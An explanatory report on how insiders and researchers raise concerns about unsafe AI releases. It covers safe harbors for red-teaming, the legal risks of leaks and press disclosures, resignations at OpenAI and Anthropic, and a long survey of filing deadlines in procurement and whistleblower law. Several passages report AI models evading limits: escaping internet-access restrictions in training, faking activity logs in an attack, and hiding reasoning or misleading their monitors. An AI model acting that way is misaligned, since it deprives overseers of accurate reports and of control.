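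OpenAI's spokesperson said the company acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised. This is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account unless "immediately" means from the moment the right engineers saw the report. The delay shows a weakness in the official channel, since most researchers do not have friends at OpenAI they could contact instead.

### Safe harbors and AI flaw reports

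A researcher testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack may look exactly like someone planning one. The developer's automatic systems may suspend the researcher's account, and the terms of service may forbid the test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers offer two protections to researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. The first is a legal safe harbor, under which the developer would not sue them. The second is a technical safe harbor, under which the developer would not suspend their accounts for the research and would give them a proper way to appeal mistaken suspensions.

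A developer's promise not to take legal action is useful because the law protects researchers only partially. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it concerns security flaws, so someone testing whether a model gives dangerous biological advice can't be certain that it applies.

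Developers reasonably worry that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that a university or another trusted body could vet applicants, so that the developer would not choose its own critics. A safe harbor can also exclude people who take users' data, disrupt a service or publish dangerous details before the developer can respond.

In a later paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, reward programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a central body to pass each report to every developer it might affect. A standard form would help with AI in particular because a model may behave differently each time. A developer needs to know which version the researcher tested and how often the problem appeared, since one bad answer in three attempts is very different from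 one in 10,000.

These proposals would help developers fix flaws, but they would do less to expose a bad decision to release a model. A company can accept a report of a flaw, pay for it and correct the problem without revealing whether its own staff had found it before the release. OpenAI acknowledged the Objective-See flaw in its public release notes but gave no details. A researcher who suspects that a developer knew of a danger and released the model anyway usually can't prove it without help from an insider or someone with the power to demand documents.

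## Going to journalists or the public

Some insiders disclose unsafe deployment decisions by talking to a journalist, and others publish a warning themselves. In the United States, these are the least protected ways to raise a concern. Their risk depends mostly on what they reveal.

### Opinions, descriptions and leaks

| What the person does | Example | Main risk while still employed | Main risk after leaving |
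|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes an opinion | "My company is moving too fast" | Dismissal | A claim under a non-disparagement agreement, if the person signed one |
| Describes a practice without revealing secrets | Staff write safety reports in a hurry | Dismissal, and an argument about what counts as secret | The same argument in court, and a defamation claim if the description is false |
| Leaks documents or confidential results | An unpublished test report | Dismissal, and a lawsuit over the contract and trade secrets | The same lawsuit |

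The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government, but not private employers, from punishing people for their opinions. California goes further than many states by barring employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which the state's Supreme Court has read to include campaigning for a cause. A post calling for a law to pause AI development might therefore have some protection there, but a post calling the head of research reckless probably would not.

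Publishing an opinion works best when the public already knows the facts. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February with a *New York Times* essay against advertising in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026). Readers could already see the advertising plan, so she didn't need to reveal anything.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the beginning of October had all regularly posted about AI safety on X, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. On 11 September, one of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI fired him about three weeks later. It says it did so because of his handling of confidential information. The timing doesn't prove otherwise, but it would still worry a colleague who was thinking of posting something similar.

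Truth is a defence to defamation but not to breach of contract, so someone who describes a practice accurately still has to know which details are confidential. A court is unlikely to enforce even a very broad NDA against a general remark about working in a hurry, but it might if the remark included how many hours staff had to review a particular unreleased model.

An employee can leak a secret without copying a file, for example by reciting an unpublished test score from memory. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover telling a reporter. Criminal charges are less likely than a lawsuit, because the main federal offence requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the secret's owner. Prosecutors would struggle to show that intent if an employee only wanted the public to know.

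### Why the statutes leave out the press

Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann audited computer controls at Boeing and believed managers were pressing auditors to give favourable ratings. Boeing fired them for speaking to a reporter at the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect them, because it covers only reports to the recipients it lists, and newspapers are not among them. The two men argued that a news story could bring the information to Congress or a regulator. The court answered that Congress could have protected "any disclosure", as it had for federal employees, but chose not to.

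SB 53 and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act list who may receive a protected disclosure, and neither list includes the press. EU and British law protect some public disclosures if certain conditions are met.

A reasonable argument for the American design is that an official can examine a trade secret in private, demand other relevant documents and drop the matter if the suspicion was wrong, while a false headline may do lasting damage. But this argument depends on some official being able to act, which is doubtful when an AI danger breaks no law. An employee who warns California's Attorney General about such a danger and gets no response has few protected ways to take it further.

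Federal employees have broader protection. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, learned that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights, even though it had recently warned them about a hijacking plot. He told a reporter, members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed its decision within a day of the story. It later fired him. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that federal whistleblower law could protect him because the disclosure was forbidden only by agency regulations, not by a statute. The same law could protect a government scientist who reveals the results of AI model tests, but not if the results are classified, and probably not if they include a developer's trade secrets, which a separate statute forbids officials to disclose.

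An employee at an AI company who has found a breach of law can report it to an official and then speak to a reporter. The law still protects the report to the official, but the company can say that it fired the employee for the interview.

### What protects the journalist

The journalist is in a much stronger legal position than the source. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), an unknown person had illegally recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials, and a radio host, Frederick Vopper, played the tape on air. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected Vopper because he had obtained the tape lawfully and played no part in the recording, and because the call concerned a public issue.

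The Court left open whether the same applies to trade secrets, so an AI company could still try to sue a newspaper over a leaked test report. A reporter who only received the report would have a better defence than one who told an employee how to get past the company's access controls.

Most states also have shield laws, which let journalists refuse to identify a source. California's is in the state constitution. When Apple went to court to find out who had leaked details of an unreleased product to several websites, a California appeals court held in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006) that the shield law protected the websites' writers too. There is no general federal shield statute, and under *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) a federal grand jury can require a reporter to testify.

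A company that can't make a journalist name a source can still search its own email and access logs, question the few people who worked on a test, and dismiss or sue the person it identifies. A journalist who checks a leak carelessly can make that person easier to find. In 2017 The Intercept, a news site, gave the US government a copy of a leaked intelligence report while trying to confirm that it was genuine. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed the report. Six people had, and one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her desk computer. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

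### Checking a claim before a release

Suppose an evaluator tells a reporter on Monday that a company will release a model on Friday, and that the system card will leave out a test in which the model gave correct instructions for producing a dangerous virus.

The reporter first needs to establish how the evaluator knows about the test result. Someone who ran the test, unlike someone who heard about it from a colleague, can say when it took place, which version of the model they used, how often they repeated it and who graded the answers.

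Reporters also have reason to ask a source about grievances, new employers and money. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), some people online want anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to reveal how many shares they hold and have sold. A reporter can reasonably ask this, but the answer is hard to interpret. Giving up shares suggests sincerity, but a person who has already sold them may only be speaking because they can now afford to.

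A second source helps only if that person has independent knowledge, because two people who heard the story from the same engineer count as one source. Documents are better evidence than a second source. The *New York Times* report on ignored warnings at OpenAI was convincing largely because its reporters had seen the emails.

The reporter should also ask an outside expert to look for an innocent explanation. Developers sometimes test a version of a model without its usual refusals to find out the worst it could do, and a dangerous answer from that version doesn't mean that customers will get one. A biologist can judge how important the step is from a general description, without seeing the instructions.

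The reporter then needs to ask the company a specific question. If asked whether it is confident in its testing, the company will say that it takes safety seriously. It is harder for the company to evade a question about whether any test produced correct instructions for this step, and whether the system card will mention that. The question should not repeat a file name or phrase that only a few people have seen, because that could identify the source.

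If the release is planned for Friday, the reporter might contact the company on Tuesday, ask for a reply by Wednesday evening and publish on Thursday, which leaves the company a day to add the result or postpone. If the reporter still has only one source and no documents by Thursday, it is better to wait, because a mistaken story would make the next accurate warning easier to dismiss. The evaluator could give the Attorney General the same facts on Monday, without waiting for the story.

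The story should include the model version, the number of runs and the company's response. It should leave out the instructions, any working method of bypassing the safeguards, and details that could identify the evaluator.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he reached more than 100 million people overnight, although this figure may count views rather than people.

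Press accounts of the posts mention no particular test or skipped safeguard, so a reporter had little to check. It was new for an unknown insider to say such things publicly and lose money by leaving. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps. Fortune's headline referred to what he had seen in three years at "the lab", which could easily have misled readers because he had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

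Outsiders could partly check his claim about what his colleagues believed. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, posted that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. These statements show that some insiders hold the view, but not how many do.

Supporters and critics have both called Coxon a whistleblower. He rejects the label because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers discuss in private, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He would mostly not count as a whistleblower under American law either, since he reported neither a breach of law nor a specific danger from a particular model.

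Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose story Fortune published. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but questioned his predictions.

Within days, the heads of rival laboratories agreed that development should slow down, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause it. President Trump called the appeals for a slowdown a "hoax", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. In October Coxon testified before the New York City Council (Jamaica Observer, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). He probably sped up the debate, but OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier, and many people were already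 worried.

Some critics see Coxon's resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the largest companies. Hindustan Times reported that researchers at nonprofits that have long warned of catastrophe quickly spread his statements. Some of these groups have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people worried about AI. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in the AI safety community.

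The two accounts overlap more than the critics suggest, because campaigners can publicize a decision they did not arrange. Their help may explain how someone with almost no online following reached so many people. It also makes the size of his audience poor evidence that other experts agreed with him, though it doesn't affect whether he was right.

### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson's essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", appeared in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Some outlets overstated his position. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him the leader of the Safety Systems team, but also lists Johannes Heidecke as its head. Deccan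 Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) instead says he had led transparency work.

He criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He argued that this guarantees some failures, which do more harm as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where a single mistake should not be enough to cause a disaster. He also wanted better evidence that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

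Readers could check the incidents Robinson cited because, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, the companies had already reported them. In one, an OpenAI model got around limits on its internet access during training. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, as it was supposed to. Robinson's judgement that such failures came from the company's culture and pace was new. It is harder to verify, though few people were better placed to make it. He would probably also have known if a system card had left out a bad result, but press accounts of the essay mention no such accusation.

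OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when necessary, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The reply did not directly address his complaint that staff were rushing from one launch to the next. He said he could have stayed and fought for change, but that the speed of the work made this nearly impossible (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*).

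Robinson also faced questions about who was behind his departure. He had hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention, but said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that people accused of coordinating their resignations have denied it. Hiring the firm is weak evidence that others were behind his departure, since he had no communications department like OpenAI's.

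On 18 November, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI described a system called Control Room, which lets it monitor the models running inside the company and stop them quickly. The system comes close to fixing the failed shutdown described in his essay. But OpenAI had disclosed that failure before he wrote about it, so the company already had a good reason to fix the problem.

### The Axios report

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading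 explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

These were factual claims about models that outsiders could not examine, so the sources took a greater legal risk than Coxon or Robinson, and their main protection was anonymity. A confidentiality agreement could easily cover internal test results even if nobody handed over a document.

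Some of the background was public. An unreleased version of Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and unreleased OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research had also found that the agents in that attack faked some of their activity logs, which makes the claim about misleading explanations more plausible. But the article did not identify the models or tests involved, or report how often the behaviour occurred.

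Two dozen sources are strong evidence that the debate was real, but weaker evidence of what "many employees" thought, because worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Sources familiar with the debate also may not have run the tests themselves. Some of that caution disappeared as the story spread. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* attributed the warning simply to AI staffers.

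OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the published replies, neither company denied having models that were hard to control.

Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz said it would be indefensible to wait until the following year to act. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price before the market opened that day, but nobody has shown that the article caused the drop.

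### What the warnings changed

Coxon, Robinson and the Axios sources drew attention to AI risks faster than a confidential report could have, but none is known to have stopped or delayed a particular model. MacLean's warning got a decision reversed in a day because it concerned one plan, which his agency could cancel and members of Congress could ask about by name. An official who read Coxon's posts would not have known which document to request.

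General criticism is also easier for a company to answer than a specific complaint. OpenAI responded to both Robinson's essay and the Axios report with statements about its policies. The Midas Project's complaint in February named one model and one missing safeguard, so OpenAI had to defend its reading of a particular rule.

A general warning can still encourage people with better evidence to come forward. If Casar gets the hearing he wants, legislators could ask which models were hard to control, who knew, and what happened next. Before answering, employees with evidence of a danger that broke no law would need more protection than California's general law gives them.

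## How other fields decide whether a complaint came in time

A developer accused of an unsafe release may reply that its critic should have spoken sooner. Courts and agencies in other fields often hear that objection and have detailed rules for it. A company that loses a government contract may have ten days to complain, while an employee punished for reporting fraud may have six years or more.

### The parts of a timing rule

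Suppose a builder leaves out a waterproof layer in March. In June a damp patch appears on the owner's ceiling, and in September a surveyor finds the cause. If the owner has one year to sue, the deadline could fall in the following March, June or September, depending on which event the year is counted from.

In September the owner had actual knowledge of the missing layer, but arguably had constructive knowledge sooner, because a reasonably careful person would have looked into a damp patch. Many rules use the earlier date, so owners can't gain time by ignoring the damp. A court should still allow for the time a diligent owner would have needed to find a surveyor and get an answer.

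Most filing deadlines have exceptions. A court may pause the time limit, which lawyers call equitable tolling, if something outside a diligent person's control kept them from filing on time. A building's owner would also have a good argument for more time if the builder had painted over a damp patch. Some laws add a final cut-off, after which nobody can sue even if they could not have known about the problem.

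The effect of lateness also varies. A court may refuse to hear a late complaint, or hear it and offer a smaller remedy, but neither result means the complaint was wrong.

### Ten days to challenge a contract

Besides investigating for Congress, GAO hears bid protests, complaints from companies about how federal agencies award contracts. GAO's *Reference Materials* sets out its timing rule, 4 C.F.R. 21.2. If a solicitation (the document that invites bids) contains a visible flaw, a bidder must protest before bids are due. If the agency adds the flaw later, the bidder has until the next deadline for proposals, or ten days if there is no further deadline.

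For other complaints, such as unfair scoring, the bidder has ten calendar days from when it knew or should have known the basis for its protest, whichever came first. The first day doesn't count, and a period that would end on a weekend or federal holiday runs to the next working day.

A losing bidder can also ask for a debriefing, in which the agency explains its decision. When the law requires the agency to give one, the bidder must wait for it before protesting and then has ten days to file. This probably prevents some protests, because a good explanation may satisfy the bidder.

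*Wright Brothers Aero, Inc* (2025) shows how strictly GAO applies the rule. In February 2025 a defence agency gave a rival the contract to refuel aircraft at the airport in Dayton, Ohio. Wright Brothers protested, and the agency agreed to re-evaluate the bids. In April a contracting officer confirmed by email that the same rival had won. Wright Brothers waited for a formal notice with more details.

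| Date in 2025 | What happened or fell due |
|---|---|
| 15 April | The email arrives, and the ten days start |
| 18 April | Last day to request a required debriefing |
| 25 April | Last day to protest |
| 28 April | Wright Brothers asks for a debriefing |
| 25 May | Wright Brothers protests, 30 days late |

GAO dismissed the protest. It reasoned that the company already knew from the February notice and the April email who had won, at what price and why. A bidder does not need "perfect knowledge" before it protests, and waiting 40 days for unspecified extra information is not diligent. GAO acknowledged that the agency had handled the company's questions poorly. The reply the company was waiting for would not have contained anything it needed for its case, though the result still seems harsh on a small business.

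If Wright Brothers had asked for a debriefing by 18 April and the agency had held it on 30 April, the ten days would have ended on Saturday 10 May, so a protest on Monday 12 May would have been in time. But it would have been too late for an automatic stay, which normally freezes the contract during the protest. *Late is Late*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, explains that a bidder who wants this stay has only five days after a required debriefing, which here would have ended on 5 May. The rival could therefore have gone on refuelling aircraft while GAO heard the case.

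Without a required debriefing, a bidder has ten days from the award to secure the stay, so a company that isn't notified can miss the deadline before it learns that it lost the contract. ACC (2025), an association of company lawyers, summarises a case in which the agency's system apparently never sent a security company notice of an award, and the award appeared in the public database only 11 days after it was made. The Court of Federal Claims, which also hears bid protests, decided that equitable tolling could extend the deadline.

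GAO can hear a late protest if there is good cause or if the protest raises an issue significant to the procurement system. *Guardian DB Services, LLC* (2025) defines good cause as a compelling reason beyond the protester's control, and a significant issue as one of widespread interest that GAO has not yet decided. GAO rarely uses either exception, since frequent use would make the deadline meaningless. Guardian had protested on 1 July, four days late, and argued that its debriefing had never ended because the agency had left questions unanswered. GAO disagreed because the agency had clearly told Guardian on 17 June that the debriefing was closed.

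A bidder that complains to the agency first can still go to GAO if the first complaint was in time. It must do so within ten days of when it knew or should have known that the agency had acted against it. The agency does not have to refuse in writing. If it opens the bids without acting on the complaint, that also starts the ten days.

Even the time of day can matter. One set of solicitations closed at 5 p.m. Mountain time on Friday 15 May 2026, which is 7 p.m. in Washington, where GAO's filing day ends at 5:30 p.m. According to PubKGroup's *Courts, Boards, & GAO*, a company that filed three protests that evening was too late because GAO treated them as filed the following Monday.

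### Bidders who stay silent

Blue & Gold Fleet ran the ferries to Alcatraz when the National Park Service invited new bids in 2004. A rival, Hornblower, won. Blue & Gold protested that Hornblower's bid left out wages and benefits required by federal law, which made its finances look better than they were.

In *Blue & Gold Fleet, L.P. v. U.S.* (2007), the Federal Circuit held that Blue & Gold's wage-law objection was a complaint about the solicitation, which had not told bidders to take that law into account. Blue & Gold could have raised the point before bids were due. A bidder who has the chance to object to a visible error but says nothing until bidding closes waives the objection and can't raise it later in the Court of Federal Claims. The court relied partly on a statute that requires courts to consider the need to resolve these cases quickly.

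Morrison Foerster's *Sekri, Inc. v. United States* explains that without the rule, a bidder could notice a flaw in the document, keep quiet while everyone else relied on it, and complain only after losing.

A bidder does not waive a complaint about a hidden flaw, so cases often depend on how visible the flaw was. In 2021 the Department of Veterans Affairs invited bids for medical software. The solicitation based its quantities on 24 sites a year, but it also described the contract as national and listed 148 facilities. A company called Utech did not bid, partly because it thought the contract was small. It first complained more than a year after bids were due, although the department had not yet chosen a winner. In *Utech, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the Federal Circuit held that any ambiguity was obvious enough that a reasonable company would have asked about it before the deadline.

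The waiver rule is harder to defend when the bidder had to predict the problem. In 2020 the court applied it to a small business whose contest followed a separate one open to companies of any size. Some losers of the first contest could use their debriefings to improve their bids in the second. *Federal Circuit Panel Split Over Application and Survival of Blue and Gold* reports that the majority said the small business should have foreseen this, while Judge Jimmie Reyna dissented and questioned the whole rule. Congress gave people six years to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and critics argue that judges should not invent a much shorter period. They have a good point in this case, because a company that failed to predict a problem was probably not staying silent as a tactic.

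A bidder can preserve an objection without going straight to court. The following year, according to *Blue & Gold Safe For Now* (2021), the Federal Circuit held that a company could still sue after the award if it had objected to the agency before bids were due, but cautioned that the company might not get all the relief it wanted.

### When a bidder knows enough

Uniplex bid to supply Britain's National Health Service (NHS) with haemostats, which control bleeding. The NHS rejected the bid in a letter of 22 November 2007, according to Monckton Chambers' *Court of Justice rules on national time limits* (2010), and explained its decision in more detail in mid-December. The company sued on 12 March 2008, according to Mondaq's *You don't need to be prompt, just don't be too late*. That was more than three months after the rejection but less than three months after the explanation.

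In *Uniplex (UK) Ltd v NHS Business Services Authority* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a British rule that required bidders for public contracts to sue "promptly and in any event within three months". The court held that the period must run from when the bidder knew or ought to have known of the breach. A bidder that knows only that it lost does not yet have that knowledge, because it needs the reasons for the decision to judge whether anyone broke the rules. The court also rejected the requirement to sue "promptly", which let judges dismiss claims brought within the three months and made the real deadline unpredictable.

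GAO told Wright Brothers not to wait for more information, but Wright Brothers already knew why it had lost. Uniplex at first did not, so the difference does not necessarily show that GAO is less generous.

Under the test English courts adopted in 2011, the time limit starts to run when the bidder knows "facts which apparently clearly indicate, though they need not absolutely prove, an infringement". The High Court explained in *Bromcom Computers plc v United Learning Trust* (2021) that this requires more than suspicion but much less than confidence of winning. If the public body withholds information that the bidder needs, the time limit does not start to run. Once the bidder knows of one breach, discovering another breach of the same duty in the same decision does not normally restart it.

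Since February 2025, Britain's *Procurement Act 2023* (2023) has given suppliers 30 days to bring a claim, beginning with the day they first knew or ought to have known of the circumstances behind it. A court may extend this for a good reason, but never beyond three months from that day. Some claims to set aside a contract or a change to one must also be brought within six months of when the parties made the contract or change.

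"Beginning with" means that the first day counts, which it does not under GAO's rule. In *Oracle Security Services Limited v Barts Health NHS Trust & Anor* (High Court, 2024), the defendants relied on the same words in the earlier British regulations. Oracle, a security company, received a detailed letter on 18 September 2023 and sued on 18 October. By the defendants' count, the last day to sue was 17 October.

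*Limitation in public contracts challenges*, from Local Government Lawyer, reports that they also argued Oracle had known enough months before, apparently because it had spoken to a supposed whistleblower. A private tip can therefore create a deadline for the person who receives it, and so can a document. Pinsent Masons' *High Court judgment highlights need for prompt action in procurement challenges* reports that the court rejected an NHS trust's challenge to a tender run by Cornwall Council after counting the 30 days from when the trust opened the tender documents.

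A complainant may still have a remedy if the announcement of a decision was misleading. Under the Procurement Act, a court can set aside a signed contract if the claimant lost a proper opportunity to object because the public body failed to publish a required award notice. An inaccurate notice counts as unpublished. In August 2026 a judge allowed a charity called Apasen to argue that a London council's notice was inaccurate because it claimed an urgency that did not exist (Solicitor News' *High Court keeps contract award notice challenge alive*). The judge has not yet decided whether the notice was inaccurate.

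### Deadlines for retaliation claims

Whistleblower laws generally set no deadline for the disclosure itself. An employee in California could report a two-year-old violation of law to the Attorney General and still be protected. Their deadlines apply to the lawsuit or complaint an employee brings over the employer's retaliation.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report fraud at public companies. An employee has 180 days from the retaliation, or from becoming aware of it, to complain to the Department of Labor. The department may accept a late complaint if, for example, the employee sent it to the wrong agency within the 180 days.

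When an employer announces a dismissal months before it takes effect, whether a complaint is on time can depend on which date starts the filing period. In *Delaware State College v. Ricks* (1980), a college denied tenure to Columbus Ricks, a professor, and told him in June 1974 that his final contract would end a year later. He complained of discrimination to a federal agency in April 1975, while he was still teaching there. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that he was too late. The filing period had started when the college made its decision and told him about it, and his internal grievance did not pause it.

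The professor's time to file ran out before his job ended, and the same could happen to a whistleblower. If a company tells an engineer on 1 March that her job will end on 31 August, and a court applies *Ricks*, her 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley run out on 28 August. She could also miss the deadline by waiting for the outcome of an internal appeal. The rule gives both sides a certain date, but it can force an employee to bring a claim while she still hopes the company will change its mind.

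California's highest court refused to follow *Ricks* for wrongful dismissal claims under state law. In *Romano v. Rockwell International* (1996), it counted the filing deadline from the day the employee left, more than two years after the company had told him he would lose his job. The court wanted to avoid claims that might prove unnecessary. This seems the better rule for an employee who is trying to settle a dispute, although it leaves the employer uncertain for longer.

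An employee normally has three years to sue under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, or one year to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. A common-law claim that a dismissal violated public policy has a two-year limit. SB 53's whistleblower section sets no deadline, so the ordinary three-year limit probably applies, but no court appears to have decided this.

The Dodd-Frank Act allows more time. Its periods are six years from the retaliation and three years from when the employee knew, or reasonably should have known, the important facts, and no claim can come more than ten years after the retaliation. It makes more sense to apply whichever of the first two periods ends later, even though the act literally bars a claim once either ends, because otherwise the ten-year limit would never matter. Gitau and colleagues read the same periods in the proposed AI Whistleblower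 Protection Act this way.

The longer periods matter most for retaliation that the employee can't see. If a company secretly blacklisted a former evaluator on 1 June 2027 and she found out on 1 May 2032, six years from the blacklisting would end on 1 June 2033, but three years from her discovery would give her until 1 May 2035. If she found out only in March 2036, she would have until 1 June 2037 because of the ten-year limit.

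### Delay and SEC awards

The SEC considers how quickly a person disclosed wrongdoing when it sets a whistleblower award. Awards range from 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, and under Rule 21F-6 unreasonable delay can reduce the percentage, but not below 10 percent. On $50 million collected, the difference between the highest and lowest award is $10 million.

The SEC considers whether the person knew the relevant facts but took no reasonable steps to report or stop the violation, and whether they came forward only after learning of an investigation. It also considers whether they had a legitimate reason to wait. The rule sets no fixed number of days, which makes it fairer to people in unusual situations but harder to predict.

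In 2014 the SEC awarded more than $30 million to a whistleblower who it found had unreasonably delayed reporting. It reduced the award, but by less than it might have, because part of the delay came before Congress created the award programme. The following year it paid about $325,000 to a former employee of an investment firm and said the award could have been higher if the person had not waited to report until after leaving the firm. Waiting may be sensible for someone who fears dismissal, but investors can keep losing money in the meantime.

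Some people have to wait before they can qualify for an SEC award. The SEC generally excludes information from compliance staff, internal auditors, outside accountants and senior managers who learned of the problem through their company's internal processes. They can usually qualify 120 days after telling their supervisor or a suitable senior person, such as the chief compliance officer, or after receiving the information if those people already knew. An internal auditor who reported internally on 1 March could go to the SEC on 29 June and seek an award.

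The company pays these people to find problems, and the SEC did not want them to bypass the company for a reward. But they do not have to wait if they reasonably believe that disclosure is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. In 2015 a compliance officer received about $1.5 million under the first exception, after management learned of the problem and failed to stop it.

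A separate rule helps employees who report internally first. If they go to the SEC within 120 days of telling the company, the SEC treats their information as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report, so they don't lose their place to someone who went to the SEC in the meantime.

### Hidden wrongs and long silences

For many claims, the filing period starts when the wrong happens, even if the victim knows nothing about it. Under the discovery rule, it starts when the victim discovers the wrong or reasonably should have. The hard question is how much the victim must discover before the period starts.

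In *Merck v. Reynolds* (2010), investors accused the drug company Merck of misleading them about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. They had two years from discovering the facts to sue, and they sued on 6 November 2003. Merck argued that this was too late because they should have known by November 2001. By then, a published study had found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, another painkiller. The Food and Drug Administration had also publicly warned Merck that its marketing played down this result.

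The Supreme Court ruled for the investors. Securities fraud requires an intent to deceive, or something close to it, and Merck had offered the innocent explanation that naproxen might protect the heart. The public evidence did not show that Merck disbelieved this. The Court held that the time limit starts to run when a reasonably diligent investor would have discovered the violation, including the company's state of mind. Facts that would make a reasonable person start investigating are not enough by themselves. Investors still can't sue more than five years after the violation.

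Courts may also allow more time if the wrongdoer hid the wrong, which is called fraudulent concealment. In *Bailey v. Glover* (1874), a bankrupt man had secretly transferred property to relatives to keep it from his creditors. The Supreme Court did not let him rely on a two-year limit that had expired while the fraud was hidden. Courts usually require an active attempt to hide the wrong, or silence from someone with a duty to speak, and the victim must still have been diligent. A company that merely does not disclose its mistakes has not necessarily concealed them in this sense.

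In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the discovery rule does not apply when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud, so the agency's five years to sue begin when the fraud occurs. The Court reasoned that the SEC exists to look for fraud and has powers to demand evidence, while a victim may have no reason to suspect anything. An insider who reports a fraud six years after it occurred may therefore be too late for the SEC to seek those penalties.

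Laches is an older defence with no fixed period. A court may refuse a remedy only if the claimant delayed unreasonably and the delay harmed the other side, for example because a witness died or the defendant spent money it would otherwise have saved.

Paula Petrella owned the copyright in a screenplay behind the film *Raging Bull*. She renewed it in 1991 but did not sue the studio, MGM, until 2009. Copyright owners have three years from each infringement to sue, and she limited her damages claim to the three years before her suit. In *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that laches could not bar a damages claim brought within the deadline Congress had set. Her delay could still affect other remedies, such as an order to stop distributing the film. Critics of the *Blue & Gold* rule rely on the Court's reasoning about deadlines set by Congress.

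### Why some periods are short

| Rule | What starts the clock | How long | Effect of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, visible flaw in a solicitation | The flaw appears in the solicitation | Until bids are due | Dismissal, with rare exceptions |
| GAO, other protests | The bidder knew or should have known, or a required debriefing took place | 10 days | Dismissal, with rare exceptions |
| *Blue & Gold* waiver | The bidder could have objected to a visible flaw | Until bids are due | The bidder can't raise the objection in court |
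| Procurement Act 2023 | The supplier knew or ought to have known | 30 days | The claim fails unless a court extends the time, up to three months |
| Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation | Retaliation, or awareness of it | 180 days | This claim is lost, though others may remain |
| Dodd-Frank retaliation | Retaliation, or when the employee knew or should have known | 6 or 3 years, with a ten-year limit | The claim fails |
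| California, section 1102.5 lawsuit | Retaliation | Normally 3 years | The claim fails |
| SEC award | The person knew the facts and could have reported them | No fixed period | A smaller award, but at least 10 percent |
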